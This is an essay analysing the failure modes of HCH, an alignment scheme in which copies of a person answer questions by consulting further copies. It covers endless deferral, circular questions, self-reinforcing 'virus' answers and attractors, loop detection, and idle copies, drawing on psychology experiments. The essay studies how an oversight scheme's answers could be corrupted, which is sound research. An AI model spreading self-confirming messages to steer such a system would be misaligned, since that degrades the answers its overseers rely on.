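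The chain would also be harmless if each level mattered less than the one before. Suppose that changing a reply changes the answer that uses it by at most half as much. Then the tenth copy down can change the top answer by at most 1/2¹⁰ of its full range, which is less than a thousandth, so a guess there would do little damage. Some refinements of method are probably like this. But switching from one column of the table to the other can change the value of a distant life from 1 to 1/145, and disagreements higher up need not have smaller effects.

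### When each copy asks two questions

A careful person may ask more than one subquestion, such as how to approach the problem and what could go wrong with the obvious approach. The tree then branches, and even occasional deferral can make it grow forever. The standard model of this kind of branching is the Galton–Watson process, which Francis Galton and Henry Watson developed in the 1870s to study how surnames die out. Here questions correspond to fathers and their subquestions to sons.

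Suppose each node asks two subquestions with probability 0.4 and otherwise answers. On average it asks 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The expected number of nodes is therefore 1 at the top, 0.8 on the next level, 0.8² on the one after, and so on. The whole tree has an expected size of

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

The size of the tree varies considerably around its average of 5 nodes. In 60% of cases the top node answers at once, so the tree has a single node. In the other 40%, the top node starts two trees that average 5 nodes each, for an average total of 11 including the top node.

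Now raise the probability to 0.6, so that a node asks 1.2 subquestions on average. The expected number of nodes grows by a fifth with each level, and the sum is infinite. Some trees still end. Let q be the probability that a tree does. Either the top node answers, with probability 0.4, or it asks two questions and both of the trees below it end:

q = 0.4 + 0.6q².

Multiplying by 5 and rearranging gives

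3q² − 5q + 2 = (3q − 2)(q − 1) = 0,

so q is either 2/3 or 1. To see which, let qₙ be the probability that the tree ends within n levels. It starts at q₀ = 0, and each further level gives qₙ₊₁ = 0.4 + 0.6qₙ². If qₙ is no more than 2/3, then qₙ₊₁ is at most 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/9 = 2/3. The probability keeps rising but can never pass 2/3, so that is its limit. The tree never ends with probability 1/3.

The tree of subquestions is certain to end if each copy asks fewer than one on average, and may go on forever if each asks more. If each copy asks two questions half the time and none otherwise, the average is exactly one. The tree still ends with probability 1, but its expected size is infinite. The chain in which copies forwarded the question nine times out of ten was sure to end because it averaged only 0.9 questions per copy. If deferring means asking ten questions, the tree has some chance of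 going on forever when copies defer more than 10% of the time.

So far a node has needed both replies before it could answer. Suppose instead that either reply is enough, as when a copy asks about two rival approaches and can use whichever answer arrives. Let f be the probability that a node never answers. This happens only if the node asks and both subquestions fail, so f = 0.6f². The solutions are 0 and 1/0.6, and the second is greater than 1, so f must be 0. The top node therefore gets an answer with probability 1, although the full tree still has a one-in-three chance of being infinite. A person who asks for alternatives is much less likely to defer forever than one who insists on resolving every preliminary question.

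All these figures rest on the assumption that each node decides whether to ask independently of the others and is equally likely to ask at every level. That assumption is doubtful for copies of one person. They share a policy, so their decisions differ mainly because their questions differ, and a subquestion of a hard judgment is likely to be another hard judgment.

As an extreme case, suppose 40% of the questions people bring to HCH are hard judgments. The person always asks two subquestions about a hard judgment, both of them also hard judgments, and answers everything else directly. The top node asks two subquestions 40% of the time, as in the model where trees averaged five nodes and were certain to end, but now 40% of the trees never end.

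Deferral can also depart from the model in the opposite direction, with questions getting easier at each level. If the probability of asking starts at 0.6 and halves with each level, the expected numbers of nodes on successive levels are 1, 1.2, 0.72, 0.216 and so on. These add up to about 3.2, and the tree ends with probability 1. We can therefore use the average number of questions per node to predict whether deferral will end only if we also know whether hard judgments lead to easier ones.

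The model also assumes that new questions never run out. But Christiano limits the size of a question, so there are only finitely many, and an endless chain would eventually have to repeat one.

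## Questions that wait for each other

When a copy receives exactly the same question and attached material as an earlier copy in the chain, it asks the same subquestion, and the steps between the two copies repeat. The questions form a cycle in which each can't be answered until the next one is, and the last can't be answered until the first is.

In Steiner's example, a copy who is asked about malaria vaccines first asks another copy about malaria drugs, and a copy who is asked about drugs first asks another about vaccines. Both habits are sensible, because a vaccine matters less if cheap drugs cure the disease, and a drug matters less if hardly anyone catches it. But the first vaccine copy waits for a drug copy, who waits for a second vaccine copy, and the tree keeps growing with new nodes for the same two questions while neither gets answered.

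### Chess games that repeat

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano warns that someone who analyses chess without realising that a game can loop may create a cycle. The oracle could then give the position any value, even though the right answer is a draw.

Suppose White can check the black king again and again, and every other white move loses. Black has only one legal reply to each check, and the original position returns after two checks. A copy asked who wins with White to move compares the loss from the other moves with the oracle's reply about the position after the check, and returns whichever is better for White. A copy asked about a position with Black to move returns the oracle's reply about the next position, since there is only one legal move. Every copy has applied the rules of chess correctly whether all the replies are "White wins", all are "Black wins" or all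 are "draw".

To find the draw, one has to start from the positions where the game ends. *Games and Argumentation* (Ludäscher and Xia, 2023) describes the method for games that a player loses by running out of moves. The method first marks every position without a move as lost for the player whose turn it is. It then marks a position as won if some move from it leads to a lost one, and as lost if every move leads to a won one, and repeats this step until it can mark no more positions. The remaining positions are draws, because neither player can force a win and both can avoid losing by repeating moves forever.

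HCH works in the opposite direction, from the question towards the finished games, and no single copy sees all the positions. The person can still avoid the cycle by asking a slightly different question, such as whether White can force checkmate within 50 moves. The limit drops to 49 in the question about the position after White's next move, and it keeps dropping with each White move, so no question can lead back to itself.

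A single fact from outside can also settle a whole cycle. *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation* (Thapa, 2026) describes a game with two positions, where the only move from each leads to the other, so neither player can win. If the first position gains a move to one where the opponent has no moves, the first position becomes a win and the second a loss. If the added move leads instead to a position whose only move is back to itself, the game remains a draw. In the malaria case, a copy could end the cycle by answering from a published trial, but not by asking another circular question.

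### Three pairs of questions

The harm a cycle does depends on how the answers affect each other. Suppose the answer to question A is yes exactly when the answer to question B is yes. For example, two newspapers might each report that a minister will resign only because the other does. The answers are consistent if both are yes or both are no, and nothing in the questions favours either pair.

Now suppose that A is the opposite of B, and B is the same as A. If A is true, so is B, which makes A false. If A is false, so is B, which makes A true. No assignment of true and false works. A solution appears only if the answers may be random. Let a and b be the probabilities of answering "true". Then

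a = 1 − b and b = a,

so both are 1/2. This is the contrary person, who always says the opposite of the oracle, spread over two questions.

In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that a consistent oracle can exist even for a machine that asks the oracle what the machine will return and then returns the opposite. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, such an oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random where it would otherwise face a paradox. Christiano expected that the predictor in his training scheme would likewise give every answer the same probability when asked to predict what it won't predict.

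A random answer is sometimes the right one. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. No pair of fixed choices suits both players, so the best either can do is choose at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives all players access to one shared oracle that can answer at random, so that they can reason about each other without an infinite regress. But a random answer doesn't help someone who asks a factual question, such as whether a vaccine is safe.

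In some games, positions form a loop in which each is won exactly if the next is lost. *Founded Semantics and Constraint Semantics of Logic Rules* (2016) shows that a loop of odd length has no consistent assignment of wins and losses, while a loop of even length has two, each the reverse of the other. All these positions are draws, so a set of answers can be consistent and still be wrong about every position in the loop.

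The third pair is harmless. A company's canteen and its cleaning department each spend £10,000 on wages, and each does half its work for the other. The full cost of either department is its own wages plus half the full cost of the other. In thousands of pounds,

A = 10 + B/2 and B = 10 + A/2.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives A = 15 + A/4, so the only solution is A = 20 and B = 20. Each department does the other half of its work, worth £10,000, for the rest of the company, and the two halves add up to the £20,000 that the company actually spent on wages.

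Repeated revision converges on this solution from any starting point. If both departments begin with a guess of 0, their next estimates are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. If they begin with 100, the next are 60, 40 and 30. The error halves each round, so 20 rounds reduce an error of a million to less than one.

Mutual dependence is legitimate here partly because the wages come from outside the loop, whereas the newspapers have no outside source. The effect of each answer on the other must also be weak enough, and here a change in one moves the other by only half as much. If each department's cost included twice the other's instead of half, the equations would still have exactly one solution, −10, but estimates starting from 0 would go to 10, 30 and 70, moving further from the solution each time.

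If HCH were run as a procedure, it would never reach 20, because the canteen copy and the cleaning copy would each wait for the other's answer. Training can reach 20, because each round revises the previous round's answers. A person could also reach it by putting both equations into one question, which a single copy can solve with algebra.

The malaria questions may belong to any of these types, depending on how the person uses the replies. If each copy estimates a treatment's value mostly from medical evidence and adjusts the estimate slightly for the alternative, repeated revisions should converge. If the person recommends each treatment only when the other looks hopeless, the evidence has no influence, and recommending vaccines is as stable as recommending drugs.

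Ethics has a similar pattern. People revise their general principles and their verdicts on particular cases to fit each other. Philosophers call the point where the two agree reflective equilibrium, and Christiano uses the same term for a J that satisfies J = R[J]. The agreement is worth something only if some verdicts have support that doesn't come from the principles, as the wages do. The conviction that it is wrong to poison a future village might be one such verdict. A verdict that a copy holds only because the principle implies it can't also support the principle.

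### Answers that confirm themselves

An answer can also be stable because of its effect on the reader. In the same essay, Christiano imagines a "virus" V, an answer that leads the person who reads it to answer V to whatever question they are considering. If the oracle returns V to every question, every copy that consults it reads V and writes V, so the answers are a fixed point even though nobody would want them.

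In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Slepnev suggested much the same thing, a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into returning it. In another of his examples, which doesn't require brainwashing, HCH might be irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. A copy that trusts HCH would accept this and, having no proof to pass on, would report the same thing.

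Steiner illustrates the danger with a scene from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky. Harry can send a note to his past self and wants to use this to find the two prime factors of 181,429. If the note he receives contains the right pair of numbers, he will copy it and send it back. If the pair is wrong, he will send back the next pair to try. A wrong note would lead him to send a different one, so the only stable note should be the right answer, 397 × 457. He opens the note and finds "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME". He is so frightened that he copies it out and sends it back. Harry had planned for every pair of numbers and for a blank sheet, but not for any other message.

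Christiano thinks a literal virus is unlikely, because the person can answer some questions directly and probably wouldn't respond to them with a complicated virus. It also isn't clear that any message has such power. He worries more about weaker effects. Large searches and cycles could produce answers with surprising effects, which might spread through related questions without being copied exactly. He hopes the person can catch these by scrutinising every step closely. If that isn't possible, he would concentrate on well-founded questions. Some copy would then have to write a harmful message before any other copy could read it, so the message could no longer appear just because it sustains itself. A persuasive mistake could still spread upwards from that copy.

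### Attractors

Steiner analyses this looser kind of spreading. He calls a set of messages an attractor if a person who reads one message from the set writes another that also belongs to it. The set must be small compared with all possible messages. In his example, a copy that reads very sad text writes more very sad text, though the words can change at every step.

Each copy's first subquestion depends only on what the copy received, so passing questions down the tree applies one function over and over. A copy's answer on the way back up also depends on its own question and on other replies, so a message is at best likely to reproduce itself. If a sad tone has the same chance of fading at every level, it will eventually disappear, just as a chain of copies who forward a question nine times out of ten eventually ends. But if the chance of fading is a half at the first level, a quarter at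 the second, an eighth at the third and so on, the tone has about a 29% chance of lasting forever.

Steiner expects the strongest attractors to look like ordinary human habits, because these can recover from copying errors. A way of framing a problem survives rewording because the next reader fills in what is missing, whereas one error could ruin a pattern of flashing lights that hypnotised people into passing it on. His other suggested attractors are arguments for working on something else, apparent solutions that seem too important not to share, very funny jokes and seductive conspiracy theories.

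He admits this list is speculative. He expects such messages to make answers worse, because they last by appealing to human weaknesses, not by being well reasoned. Careful answers might also encourage more careful answers, but he sees no reason to think that all good reasoning belongs to a single attractor.

Experiments with the game of telephone offer some support for the general idea. In *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021), people listened to recorded sentences and repeated them for the next participant, producing 2,999 recordings. Chains that began with very different sentences grew more alike, and the sentences moved towards what speakers would expect to hear. The sentences were still changing when the experiment ended.

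In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran a version with language models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5. Each chain used a single model for 50 steps, and the chains started from 20 texts written by people. At every step of a chain, the model got the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text, continue it or take inspiration from it. They measured the strength of an attractor by how little the final text depended on the first one. The attractor for toxicity was stronger than the one for length, and more open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors. The effect of open-ended instructions is a reason to worry more about a question like "What should we think about next?" than about 3 × 19.

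However, these experiments tracked wording and tone, not whether an argument was sound. Unlike a copy in HCH, the participants also had no question of their own to answer. Having one may bring the copy's answer back towards the subject, much as the wages fix the cost of the canteen.

### Checking the list of earlier questions

In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Vaniver proposed a way to notice cycles. Hugh could send each new subquestion with a list of its ancestors, the questions on the path from the top of the tree. If A depends on B, B on C, and C on A, the second copy asked about A finds A already on the list. It can report that it couldn't make progress, and the copy working on C has to manage without an answer to A.

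Stopping the chain doesn't settle what the answer should be. Suppose the second copy asked about the canteen notices the repetition and guesses 0. The cleaning copy then gets 10, and the top copy returns 15 instead of 20. If the loop ran once more before the guess, the top copy would return 18.75. With the newspapers, the top copy returns the guess. When A is the opposite of B and B is the same as A, the top copy returns the opposite of the guess.

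Some subjects do have a rule for repetitions. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position comes up for the third time. *An analysis of loop checking mechanisms for logic programs* (Bol, Apt and Klop, 1991) gives an example that amounts to planning a journey in Prolog, a programming language that answers questions by reducing them to further questions. There are flights from a to b and from b to c, and a sightseeing flight that leaves from a and lands there again. Asked whether a traveller can get from a to c, the program tries the sightseeing flight first. This brings it back to the same question, so it tries that flight again and never finds the route through b. If it abandons any line of search that returns to an earlier question, it finds the route. This rules out no destinations, because a traveller can always skip a detour that ends where it began.

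Ought's *Patchwork*, a small program for experimenting with HCH, has a loop check for a more practical reason. The program assumes that a person always takes the same action in the same context, where a context is everything the person sees, including the question, their notes and any replies they have opened. To save the person work, it stores each context and repeats their earlier action when that context recurs. In a cycle, it could keep repeating actions forever without any input from the person. Ought would prefer budgets that shrink at every step to an explicit loop check.

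On this assumption, if a context is identical to one of its ancestors, the chain will never end, so the check can't raise a false alarm. If the person might act differently the second time, say because they toss a coin, a repeated context is much weaker evidence that the chain will never end.

### What the checks miss

Patchwork counts two pieces of text as equal only if they look the same when printed. A copy asked about malaria vaccines may ask about malaria drugs, and the next copy may ask about the outlook for immunisation. A person would see at once that the chain had come back to vaccines, but an exact comparison wouldn't detect this.

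If each question has only a limited number of wordings, one will eventually recur. Suppose there are N ways to word the vaccine question and each round effectively picks one at random. As in the birthday problem, the first repetition takes roughly √(πN/2) rounds. That is about 13 rounds for a hundred wordings and 1,250 for a million.

*Efficient Description Logic Reasoning in Prolog* (2009) describes a system that always finishes just by checking for exact repetitions. It drops any question already on its list of ancestors, and its limited vocabulary allows only finitely many different questions. Christiano's limit of a gigabyte per question technically gives HCH the same guarantee, but at 200 bytes a question, the list of ancestors would fill a gigabyte after five million levels, long before the questions ran out.

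A detail that changes every time can prevent a match. In Patchwork, two contexts that differ only in the remaining budget would count as different. The list of ancestors causes the same problem because it grows at every level, so a check has to compare the questions without the list.

Developers of AI agents, which work on a task by calling software tools, have had similar difficulties. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) turns each tool call and its arguments into a short code and looks for repetitions among the last 20. This catches an agent that keeps trying to read a file that doesn't exist, but a call with even slightly different arguments gets a new code and doesn't count as a repetition. *DeLoop* (2026) ignores differences in formatting, but counts a call as a repetition only if the result is also the same. Under this definition, an agent that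 asks twice whether a download has finished is not looping if the second reply is different.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports a case where a language model wrote the same phrase line after line, but the number at the start of each line and one word at the end kept changing. A strict repetition test missed the loop because of these changes, but a second test that looked only for a repeated phrase caught it.

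Ignoring numbers would be a mistake in other cases, such as Hubinger's countdown. There, questions on successive levels can differ only in the step number, and that number brings the chain to an end. A check that treated these questions as the same would stop the copies from solving a problem they can solve.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective stopping rule, and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. This method doesn't require judging the content of questions. They excluded agents that keep working without making progress when the code gives no sign of it, which would include copies that keep rewording the same question.

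One could ask another copy whether two questions mean the same thing, but this can cut off good answers. In an example adapted from Bol and colleagues, someone is looking for a person who is both insured and able to drive. Ann is insured, Bob is the only driver, and the insurance covers everyone if it covers anyone. The search finds Bob and then has to establish whether he is insured, which depends on whether anyone is. A check for similar questions would match this to the start of the search, which was also for an insured person, and stop it one step before it reaches Ann.

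Bol and colleagues prove that in Prolog, where a list of questions can keep growing, no check that looks only at the chain of ancestors can stop every endless chain without ever losing an answer. A check that also uses the program can do better, but in HCH the program is the person's policy, which nobody has written down.

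## Copies that stop thinking for themselves

A tree of copies can also finish promptly and return a sensible-looking answer that hardly any of them thought about. In a chain of copies who usually forward the question, for example, all but the last are idle nodes, which means they return an answer that their own thinking did nothing to produce.

Idleness is harder to notice than endless deferral, which is easy to spot because no answer arrives. The copy that asked sees only the reply, which may look the same whether or not anybody thought about the question.

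### Delegating most of the work

A copy can delegate nearly everything without being idle. One way to check is to imagine removing it from the tree and sending the reply from below straight to the copy above. The copy working on 300 × 5019 only added two zeros, but without it the top copy would receive 15,057 instead of 1,505,700.

This check wrongly classes a copy as idle when it verifies an answer and finds it correct. Suppose a copy receives a total, adds up the figures again, gets the same result and passes the total on. Removing the copy would change nothing here, but the copy would have caught a wrong total. So a copy is idle only if it would have done no better than a simple relay whatever reply it had received.

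By this standard, some copies that look busy are idle. A copy asked whether a hospital should offer assisted dying might consult three others and return the first reply without comparing it with the rest. Or it might ask for the best arguments on each side and then report only that both sides have good arguments. A leaf can be idle too, if it just writes down what people usually say. None of this shows in the shape of the tree, because a copy asks the same three subquestions whether it weighs the replies or picks the first one.

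Ought points out that a worker can reduce her responsibility by doing a tiny part of a task and passing on the rest, but she can do this badly. She might take on too much herself, divide the task poorly, or not make clear how far others can rely on her result. Suppose the copy working on assisted dying asks one copy about the effects on patients and another about the effects on staff, then combines their replies. Both replies may be excellent, but nobody has thought about the patients' families, and the lower copies can't fix this because neither sees the whole question. The top copy's choice of subquestions mattered more than anything the other two did, though it took perhaps a minute.

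Ought also describes a version in which no answer is final. Each question starts with the answer "I don't know", and copies can repeatedly make small improvements or pass if they don't see one. If every copy passes, the answer stays "I don't know", so anyone can see that nobody has done anything. In plain HCH, even an idle copy has to send an answer, which others may rely on.

### Why thinking can seem pointless

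A conscientious person can conclude that they should pass on a question instead of thinking it through. Suppose each copy has fifteen minutes, and one has only a half-formed view after spending ten on a hard question. It could ask the machine the same question. The copy that receives it is equally able, has a full fifteen minutes, and will reply immediately from the first copy's perspective. Five more minutes of thinking while tired seem unlikely to produce a better answer, so the first copy forwards the question and returns the reply.

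The copy's only false belief about the copy below is that the copy below will use its fifteen minutes to produce an answer. After ten minutes, the copy below will have the same half-formed view and find the same argument for forwarding the question. The first copy failed to expect the other to do what it was about to do itself. Since the copies share a policy, the first copy is in effect deciding for all of them, and if they all forward the question, nobody answers.

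If every copy instead writes down its best view when its time runs out, the answer is as good as one person can manage in fifteen minutes. Passing the question to the next copy with notes on the ten minutes' work would be even better, because that copy wouldn't have to repeat the work.

Forwarding the question unchanged doesn't improve the answer, even if the first copy's choice doesn't cause the copy below to forward it too. If the copy below would think properly, its answer should be about as good as the one the first copy could reach in its own fifteen minutes, since they are the same person with the same machine. If the copy below would forward the question, the first copy would do better to answer it. At most, forwarding saves the first copy some effort.

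This argument only covers what a clear-headed copy should do. People leave dirty cups in an office sink even though they know what would happen if everyone did. A copy with an unpleasant question may not think about policies at all, or may understand the argument and still feel that another copy should handle this particular question. It may also refuse to take part. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, once imagined HCH with copies of himself and concluded that most of them would politely rebel and return something like "lol nope". To find out what people are likely to do, we have to look at how they behave when they can leave a decision or a task to someone else.

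### Handing over unpleasant choices

Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham studied buck-passing in a series of experiments in 2016. In one, described in Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, participants imagined that they or their boss needed a hotel for a business trip. They could choose the hotel or leave the choice to an office manager. They delegated more often when the room was for the boss, especially if the options were unappealing two-star hotels rather than five-star ones. In experiments on hotels, meals and business decisions, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it was for someone else as when it was for themselves.

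Fear of blame explained some of this. Participants delegated more when the boss would know who had made the booking. But even when the boss would never know, they delegated more than when they were booking for themselves. Steffel concluded that people will delegate just to avoid feeling responsible for someone else's bad outcome.

This feeling could easily arise in HCH, where nearly every copy answers on behalf of someone else. However, participants avoided delegating to junior colleagues, or to anyone if they would still be officially responsible themselves. The delegate's expertise didn't matter much. Participants also didn't try to avoid the decision by tossing a coin or putting it off, which would have left them just as responsible. It isn't obvious whether people would delegate to copies for the same reasons. A copy has the same rank as the person who consults it, but it is also the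 same person, so handing it a decision may not feel like getting rid of the decision.

People also hand over choices just because they are difficult. Roberto (2018) summarises eight experiments by Steffel and Williams in which consumers were more likely to ask someone else to choose when a choice felt hard, partly because they wanted to avoid regretting it. This is a bad sign for HCH, because people can regret a choice that nobody else knows about. It also suggests that the person would work out 3 × 19 themselves but delegate the hard questions, which they have most reason to think about.

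*Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (Bao, Edelson and Hare, 2026) separates how well people decide from how sure they feel. Participants sat in groups of four strangers who had played team games to get acquainted. They then worked alone, judging which of two circles, shown for 0.7 seconds, contained more dots. One circle always had 50 dots and the other had 2 to 24 more. In some rounds, the answer affected only the participant's own payment, and in others everyone in the group earned the same amount based on it.

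Participants were less confident when other people's money was at stake, though they were just as accurate. The gap in confidence remained when Bao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 108 people who learned after each round whether they had been right. The size of the stakes doesn't seem to explain the gap, because participants who played only for themselves were just as confident when the prize was four times as large.

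In another version, participants could leave the judgment to a panel of experts. When the experts were right 90% of the time, participants consulted them more often when deciding for the group than when deciding for themselves, and their lower confidence was enough to explain the difference. Responsibility for the group had no clear effect on how often participants consulted experts who were right 70% of the time.

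A copy is no more expert than the person consulting it, but low confidence could make it seem more expert. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time but feels only 70% sure. If they judge themselves by how sure they feel and the copy by its record, the copy will seem better, even though they are equally good. Every copy could defer to the next for the same reason. A person who remembered that the copy has the same doubts would have no reason to prefer its answers.

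Somewhat reassuringly, participants in the experiment preferred on average to keep control, and they earned less than they could have because they used the experts too little. At least when judging dots, people seem more inclined to delegate too little than too much. However, participants knew the experimenters would announce their earnings in front of the group, so fear of embarrassment may have contributed to their loss of confidence.

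Giving work to others can also change how people feel about the result. *Only giving orders?* reports that people who gave commands had a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome. This happened with harmless outcomes as well as harmful ones, so guilt can't fully explain it. A copy that only assigns subquestions might likewise feel that the answer isn't really its own, and check it less carefully.

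### Leaving it to someone else

In the classic experiment on shared responsibility, as in HCH, participants couldn't see what anyone else was doing. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms for a discussion over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One voice stammered, asked for help, choked and fell silent, apparently because of a seizure. Each student believed that either nobody else, one other person or four others could hear this.

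The students were slower and less likely to report the seizure when they thought others had heard it. The last column below shows the victim's estimated chance of getting help from at least one bystander, based on a formula from Darley and Latané and assuming the bystanders act independently.

| Bystanders | Students | Reported before the voice fell silent | Average time to report | Chance that at least one reports |
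|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

By the time the voice fell silent, the victim's chance of getting help was about the same in all three cases. Each of the five bystanders was much less likely to act than a lone bystander, but only one of them had to. Their number made up for their reluctance only because they were different people. Five identical copies with identical information would all act or all wait, so if each had a 31% chance of acting, the victim's chance of getting help would also be 31%.

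Copies in HCH are rarely in quite this position, because a question usually goes to one copy, who can't assume that four others are already working on it. The danger is greater when copies check each other's work. A copy may let a doubtful reply through because it is sure the copy above will check it, while the copy above assumes that someone already has.

Darley and Latané suggest that bystanders hold back because they share the responsibility, share any blame, and can tell themselves that somebody else must already be doing something. The students said, wrongly, that the presence of others had not affected what they did. If people can be this wrong about their own behaviour, a person's sincere promise not to leave the thinking to others is weak evidence of what they will do.

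Even those who did nothing were concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still making up their minds. A copy that is still undecided when its fifteen minutes are up could similarly become idle by passing on whatever it received.

Later research supports the general effect but finds exceptions to it. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* cites Fischer and colleagues' review of 105 studies as confirming that larger groups inhibit helping. But *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* reports that the effect disappears in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can even make people more likely to step in. In security-camera footage of public violence from the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents. A copy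 considering a question about pensions faces nothing so urgent, so the milder experiments are probably a better guide to what it would do.

A bystander's beliefs about the others also matter. *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to help when they could see someone competent nearby. A copy that believes the copy below is just as able is in a similar position. Darley and Latané had earlier told five students that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. All five still reported the seizure, but five people are too few to settle much.

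Encouragingly, people are more willing to help those they identify with. Football fans, for instance, are more likely to help an injured stranger wearing their own club's shirt than one wearing a rival's. A person in HCH has a much stronger reason to help the copy waiting for their answer than a fan has to help a fellow supporter, provided they really think of that copy as themselves.

### Shouting in a group

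Loafing is subtler than a bystander's failure to act, because everybody takes part but each person does a little less. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, had eight groups of six male students clap or cheer as loudly as they could for five seconds, either alone or with others. Pairs produced 71% of the noise one would expect from their individual performances, groups of four 51%, and groups of six 40%.

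Some of this loss could have come from bad timing or from sound waves cancelling each other out, so Latané and colleagues ran a second experiment in which participants wore blindfolds and headphones playing a recording of people shouting. In some trials, participants shouted alone but believed others were shouting too. According to Psychology Notes HQ's *Social Loafing*, the noise fell to 82% of the solo level with one imagined partner and 74% with five. Bad timing can't explain this drop, because there was nobody to coordinate with.

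People also loaf on tasks other than shouting. Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology* describes a meta-analysis of 78 studies, in which Karau and Williams found a moderate effect across different tasks and groups of people. A common explanation is that people relax when nobody can tell how much each of them contributed.

A copy in HCH can't hide in a crowd in this sense, because its reply contains no work from other copies at its level and the copy above can inspect it. A group also can't divide the task of shouting, whereas HCH is designed to divide tasks. If every copy made 74% of its full effort and produced 74% as much useful work, the tree could make up for the loss with more copies. But a copy that thinks a little less hard about how to divide a question may leave out the part that matters, and adding more copies below it won't help.

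### Would copies do better than colleagues?

The participants in these experiments dealt with other people. A tree of copies would contain only one person, so it might avoid the failings of groups. Wentworth and the computer engineer Wei Dai argued about this when discussing whether HCH would fail for the same reasons as large organisations.

Dai saw two big differences between employees and copies. Employees have different interests, even when most of them are trying to help, while copies want the same things. Organisations must also economise on employees because they are expensive, while copies cost nothing. Nearly all economic theories of why firms and markets are inefficient assume that people's interests differ. Dai argued that without this assumption, most of the inefficiency in the theories disappears.

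Wentworth replied that neither difference explains why organisations usually fail. He had worked in start-ups of about twenty people who mostly shared the same aims and weren't competing for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. In his view, organisations lack good ways of dividing problems. Even people who share goals find it hard to cut a new problem into parts that others can work on separately, and hard to tell who has done a good job in a field they don't know.

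Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, but they spent hours every week negotiating over what each could do. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything if they estimated the risk and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. This saved a lot of time, even though nobody had been trying to cheat. The price helped because each person could see from it how much their plans would burden everyone else.

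Dai accepted that gathering such information takes a lot of work, but pointed out that HCH has unlimited free labour to do it, and asked why that and shared values would still not be enough. This is a good reply to the example of the house, where the negotiations were a problem mainly because they took so long. It is a weaker reply to Wentworth's point about judging other people's work, because someone who can't tell real expertise from prestigious nonsense probably can't tell who else is able to, and any copy they ask has the same limitation.

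That would make a copy idle even if it worked hard. It could read three expert reports on a vaccine and compare them at length, but if it couldn't tell which was best, its choice would be no better than a random one, however good its intentions.

A critic of Wentworth replied that HCH needn't be efficient. It could devote more than 99% of its effort to checking, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising each other, and developers could choose an unusually careful person or group to copy. Wentworth answered that somebody still has to know which checks are worth making. If the chosen people can't work that out beforehand, he saw no reason to expect that they would with their copies' help. He may be too pessimistic. Other participants observed that groups regularly achieve things no individual could, often by dividing the work. A second person also sometimes easily sees a point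 the first one missed, though this happens less often if the second person is a copy.

Dai's argument is strongest against idleness that depends on rivalry. In experiments on the "sucker effect", people who thought they had a capable but lazy partner cut their own effort to avoid doing the whole group's work. A copy has little reason to resent another copy for doing less. Simply Psychology also describes the opposite reaction, in which people work harder on a task they care about because they expect their partners to do badly. A person who knows they tend to be careless might therefore take extra care in HCH, because every other copy is careless too.

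It is less clear whether copies would try to avoid blame. No boss will hold a copy responsible, and copies with shared values have few reasons to accuse each other. But Wentworth expects people to keep reflexes such as playing down evidence against their own answers or blaming a mistake on a subquestion. A copy starts from the state of mind of a real person, who may have spent twenty years in an office learning to avoid blame, and it could keep doing so out of habit.

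Copies can also be idle for reasons other than blame or rivalry. A copy can dread regretting its answer or feel responsible for the person who will use it, and lose confidence as a result. It can also feel that work it has assigned isn't its own, or assume that somebody else will check. These tendencies were modest in some of the experiments, and the dot-counters' reluctance to give up control had the opposite effect. But in a group of strangers, a few confident people can make up for the rest, while a tree of copies has no confident members if the person it copies isn't confident.

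## Depth limits and budgets

Developers who want delegation to end can decide in advance how deep it may go. Level 0 is the person answering alone, without a machine. At level 1 the person has a machine that returns level-0 answers, and at level n the machine returns the answers of level n − 1. If J₀ gives the person's unaided answers, then in Christiano's notation

Jₙ = R[Jₙ₋₁].

This resembles J = R[J], but each function now depends only on the one below it, so the tree must stop growing whatever policy the person follows. J₀ determines J₁, J₁ determines J₂, and so on, which gives each question exactly one answer at each level (or one set of probabilities, if the person tosses coins).

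### Three million years in ten levels

Slepnev asked Christiano to imagine a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can put ten questions to the next level. What is the hardest problem it could solve? The person at the top is at level 9, and the whole tree contains

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1)/9 = 1,111,111,111

people. At a day each, they do about three million years of work. Nine-tenths of them are at level 0 and have nobody to ask.

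Christiano guessed that this is in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity". He added that it depends on the person, that it's hard to know, and that most people aren't so optimistic. Slepnev replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what typical days would look like at the various levels. Christiano didn't answer in the thread.

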